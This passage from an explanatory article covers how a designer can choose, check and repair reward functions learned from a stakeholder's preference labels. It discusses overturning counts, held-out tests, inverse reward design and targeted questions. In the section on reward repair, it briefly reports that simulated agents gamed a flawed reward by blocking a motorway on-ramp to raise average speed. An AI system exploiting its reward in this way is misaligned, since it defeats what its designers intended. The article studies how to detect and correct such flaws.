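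The evidence is weaker than the number of positive entries suggests. Most groups had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests appear to treat labels from the same person as independent observations. The researchers judged the improvements in the learned rewards from graphs, without a statistical test.

This kind of training could also steer the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they want to change only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. But they gave participants the goals along with the rules of the game, so their results can't show whether training would change a real stakeholder's goals. The designer can't avoid influencing the answers by saying nothing, though. The researchers cite work in which people changed their judgements when they believed their answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own views to teach it a norm.

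A reasonable rule is to tell the stakeholder what to judge but not what counts as good. "Judge only what happens in this clip" is a fair instruction if the designer adds up only the rewards in the clip. "Prefer the faster car" would put the designer's answer into the labels. To test whether the wording steered the stakeholder's answers, the designer can ask a few of the same questions in neutral words and see whether a different reward function scores best.

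### How can the designer compare candidates?

Some labels will remain doubtful after these checks. A designer who tries many reward functions also faces the optimizer's curse, because luck probably raised the highest score. She can correct for this by scoring the chosen function on pairs she didn't use to choose it.

The held-out pairs should contain new clips, since one misjudged clip can affect every pair that includes it. With 12 ranked clips, the designer could use eight to choose a reward function and four to test it. This gives 28 pairs for choosing and six for testing, and leaves 32 mixed pairs unused. Six pairs are too few for a useful test, so collecting new labels is better. Each time she adjusts the reward function after seeing the held-out score, those pairs become a less independent test.

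She should also report an interval. Suppose a reward function matches 13 of 15 held-out labels, for a TAC of 0.73. If the pairs are independent, a 95% interval for the share of labels it would match in the long run is about 60% to 98%, which corresponds to a TAC between 0.19 and 0.97. An interval this wide rules out very little, and it doesn't account for false beliefs.

The overturning count is the smallest number of labels that would have to change for another candidate to win. Calculating it needs no new data. Without ties, changing a label on which two candidates disagree takes one match from the leader and gives one to the rival. If the leader is ahead by d matches, the count is therefore d/2, rounded down, plus one.

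In the driving example, the reward function that values a crash at −50 matches all six labels, and the one with −100 matches five. If the stakeholder changed her label on the gamble, the designer would choose −100 instead, so the count is one. For scores of 0.9 and 0.6 on 20 pairs, the lead is three matches and the count is two. The pairs to ask about again are those on which the leading candidates disagree.

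A high count can mislead if errors are not independent. If one candidate leads by nine matches, the count is five. But if all nine pairs involve the same crash risk, one false belief could reverse them all. The designer should therefore group the pairs by the beliefs they depend on and count how many beliefs would have to be wrong to reverse the lead.

She can also score the candidates under every plausible set of labels. Five doubtful pairs give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. If one candidate scores best under all of them, she can choose it without resolving those doubts. The driving example has no such candidate, because its one doubtful pair has two possible labels and each function scores best under one of them.

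The designer can then choose by comparing the consequences of each possible mistake. The car behaves differently under the two functions only on trips with a crash risk between about 9% and 17%. If the stakeholder's true value is −100 and the car uses −50, it takes drives that lose her up to 8.3 points each. If her true value is −50 and the car uses −100, it misses drives worth up to 4.5 points each. Unless the designer is fairly confident that the label is right, −100 is the more cautious choice.

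Finally, the designer can train agents on the best two or three candidates and measure something that doesn't depend on the labels, such as how often the car crashes. This also shows whether an agent can learn from the reward function, which TAC doesn't measure. Training only these candidates, with more than one algorithm, limits both the computation and the risk of overfitting. The outcome measure also has to cover every failure that matters, because a car that never moves would have a crash rate of zero.

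### Treating the stated reward as evidence

The methods so far produce a single reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, and stay uncertain about whatever that evidence leaves open.

They assume that a designer tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. In their model,

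P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × R).

R is the average true return of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in that environment. The constant β represents how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward function.

Suppose the designer tested the car only on trips with a crash risk below 5% or above 25%, and settled on a crash value of −50. Any value between −190 and −30 would have produced the same behaviour on those trips, so her choice of −50 is not evidence against the other values. On a new trip with a 10% risk, driving is worth 4 points if a crash is −50, but −10 if it is −190. A cautious car chooses the action with the highest worst-case value across this range, so it stays parked.

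The cautious choice depends on the reference point, which is the behaviour whose value is set to 0. In this example, staying parked is worth 0 under every candidate. If the designer instead set the risky drive to 0, parking would be worth between −6 and 10, and the same worst-case rule would choose to drive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results with the average behaviour from the training environment. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also describes comparing with a baseline as one way to plan cautiously, along with maximising the worst case for each state or for each whole trajectory.

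"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated grids where a robot had to reach a target. The designer's grid contained dirt and grass, but the test grids also contained lava, which her reward function didn't cover. A robot that took the reward function literally often crossed the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The method also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava detector. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the familiar types, because the reward was then no longer a linear function of the raw measurements, which made the inference harder.

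A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as the giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. The true reward function must be among those the robot considers possible. The experiments used no human designers.

The method also fails if the model of the designer is wrong. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes that the designer approximately solves the design problem in the training environment. This was false for the expert who wrote the Hungry-Thirsty reward function that makes the agent drink forever. A robot that made this assumption would infer that he wanted it to stand at the water. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat designers' errors as independent and leave systematic errors to future work.

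The same kind of caution could apply to preference labels, although this goes beyond what they tested. The driving stakeholder's six labels fit any crash value between −90 and 0. A car that plans for −90 drives only when the risk is below 10%, which is close to the 9% that her true value of −100 implies. Caution would protect her well here, even though one label is wrong. But as she labels more gambles under the same false belief, the range narrows around a wrong value and caution no longer protects her.

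### Asking about what is still unclear

More labels help most when they concern something the designer doesn't yet know. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a robot arm that learns from demonstrations in which the person neglected part of the task. For example, someone showing the arm how to carry coffee may keep the coffee away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people.

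Their method sorts the features of the task into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the first group, discards what it learned about the second and assumes the third hardly matters. The robot then asks for preferences between pairs of movements, picking the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. The movements in a pair tend to differ in the poorly taught features. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

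In simulations, the method produced rewards that were on average 13.0% better than a standard approach's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. Directing attention helped early on but could make results worse later. When one feature was poorly taught, results peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others.

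The simulated people were reliable in that they had no false beliefs and answered according to the true reward weights, with only random errors. When the robot told them to focus on a feature, they ignored all the others.

Merker and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task. Both the choice of questions and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and the two worked better together. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, though some participants disliked focusing on one feature. The researchers had told participants the goals of the task and told the program which features were poorly taught, so the study doesn't show what happens if the diagnosis is wrong or the person misunderstands the task.

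A designer who uses TAC can apply the same principle without the robot. When she has two leading candidate reward functions, she can search her recordings for pairs that they rank differently and use the remaining questions on those pairs.

### Repairing a faulty reward

If every candidate has flaws, the designer can try to correct one instead of choosing between them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a person's reward function and learn a correction to add to it:

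repaired reward = original reward + correction.

In each round, the designer trains an agent on the current reward function and compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an imitation of existing practice. The preference labels from these comparisons show where the agent exploits a flaw. The program then learns the smallest correction to the reward function that fits the labels. If the original reward function already agrees with a label, the correction is meant to leave the rewards of both trajectories unchanged. Otherwise, it is meant to lower the rejected trajectory's reward rather than raise the preferred trajectory's, because many flawed reward functions give too much reward to bad behaviour.

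They tested the method on four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes. In each task, the original reward function led to bad behaviour. In the traffic task, it rewarded a high average speed, so the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramp to keep other vehicles off the motorway. The repaired reward functions produced better behaviour than the reference policy in all four tasks, and the method matched or beat every competitor by the end. In three tasks, its advantage over each competitor was statistically significant in at least one round. The averages come from only three training runs. In the insulin task, performance eventually got worse when agents trained for longer on the repaired reward.

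The labels again came from a formula that applied the true reward function with random errors. In the tomato task, the original reward function fails because visiting a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered. A person who saw the tomatoes this way might approve of the visit, but the formula always used the tomatoes' actual state.

If a stakeholder holds a false belief, repair can damage a correct reward function. Suppose the designer starts with a crash value of −100, which reflects the driving stakeholder's values. The stakeholder's label on the gamble contradicts it, so the program treats parking as overrated and lowers its reward. This change raises the score from 0.67 to 1 but makes the reward function worse.

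### What is worth doing with 12 to 15 comparisons?

The designer should start with the checks that take none of the stakeholder's time, such as the overturning count, which may show that the choice depends on one or two labels. She can then ask the stakeholder to compare those pairs again in reversed order, say what they expect to happen in each, and give their preference once more after seeing the facts. This takes three extra answers per pair, or about nine if three pairs are in dispute.

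| Step | Extra cost for about 15 comparisons | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overturning count and alternative labels | A short calculation | Reasoned only |
| Repeated or reworded pairs | One answer per pair | Both revealed unstable ratings in data studied by Ghafouri and colleagues, but no test shows that they improve the choice of reward |
| Reversed order | One answer per pair | Reasoned here from how order effects work |
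| Search for circles | None if the labelled pairs overlap | Reasoned only |
| Belief questions and real frequencies | Two answers per disputed pair, plus simulated drives | Dandekar and colleagues changed preferences with videos, but didn't test correcting a false belief |
| Question matched to the calculation | None | Tested on small groups who had learned the rewards |
| Held-out labels and an interval | Ideally 15 or more new answers | Standard statistics, not tested as an aid to choosing by TAC |
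| Training the finalists | Computing time and an outcome measure | Common practice, with a known risk of overfitting |
| Targeted questions | None if they replace other comparisons | Tested in simulation and with 12 people who knew the goals |
| Inverse reward design | A planner and a record of the designer's test environment | Tested only in simulation |
| Reward repair | Several rounds of labels and training | Tested only in simulation |

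Reward repair is too expensive at this scale, and its developers simulated the labels partly because of the cost of collecting so many from experts. A few disputed pairs mainly require the stakeholder's time, which is easy to overlook. Participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study chose in about half the time with TAC, but Muslimani and colleagues point out that this comparison excludes the time needed to rank the clips.
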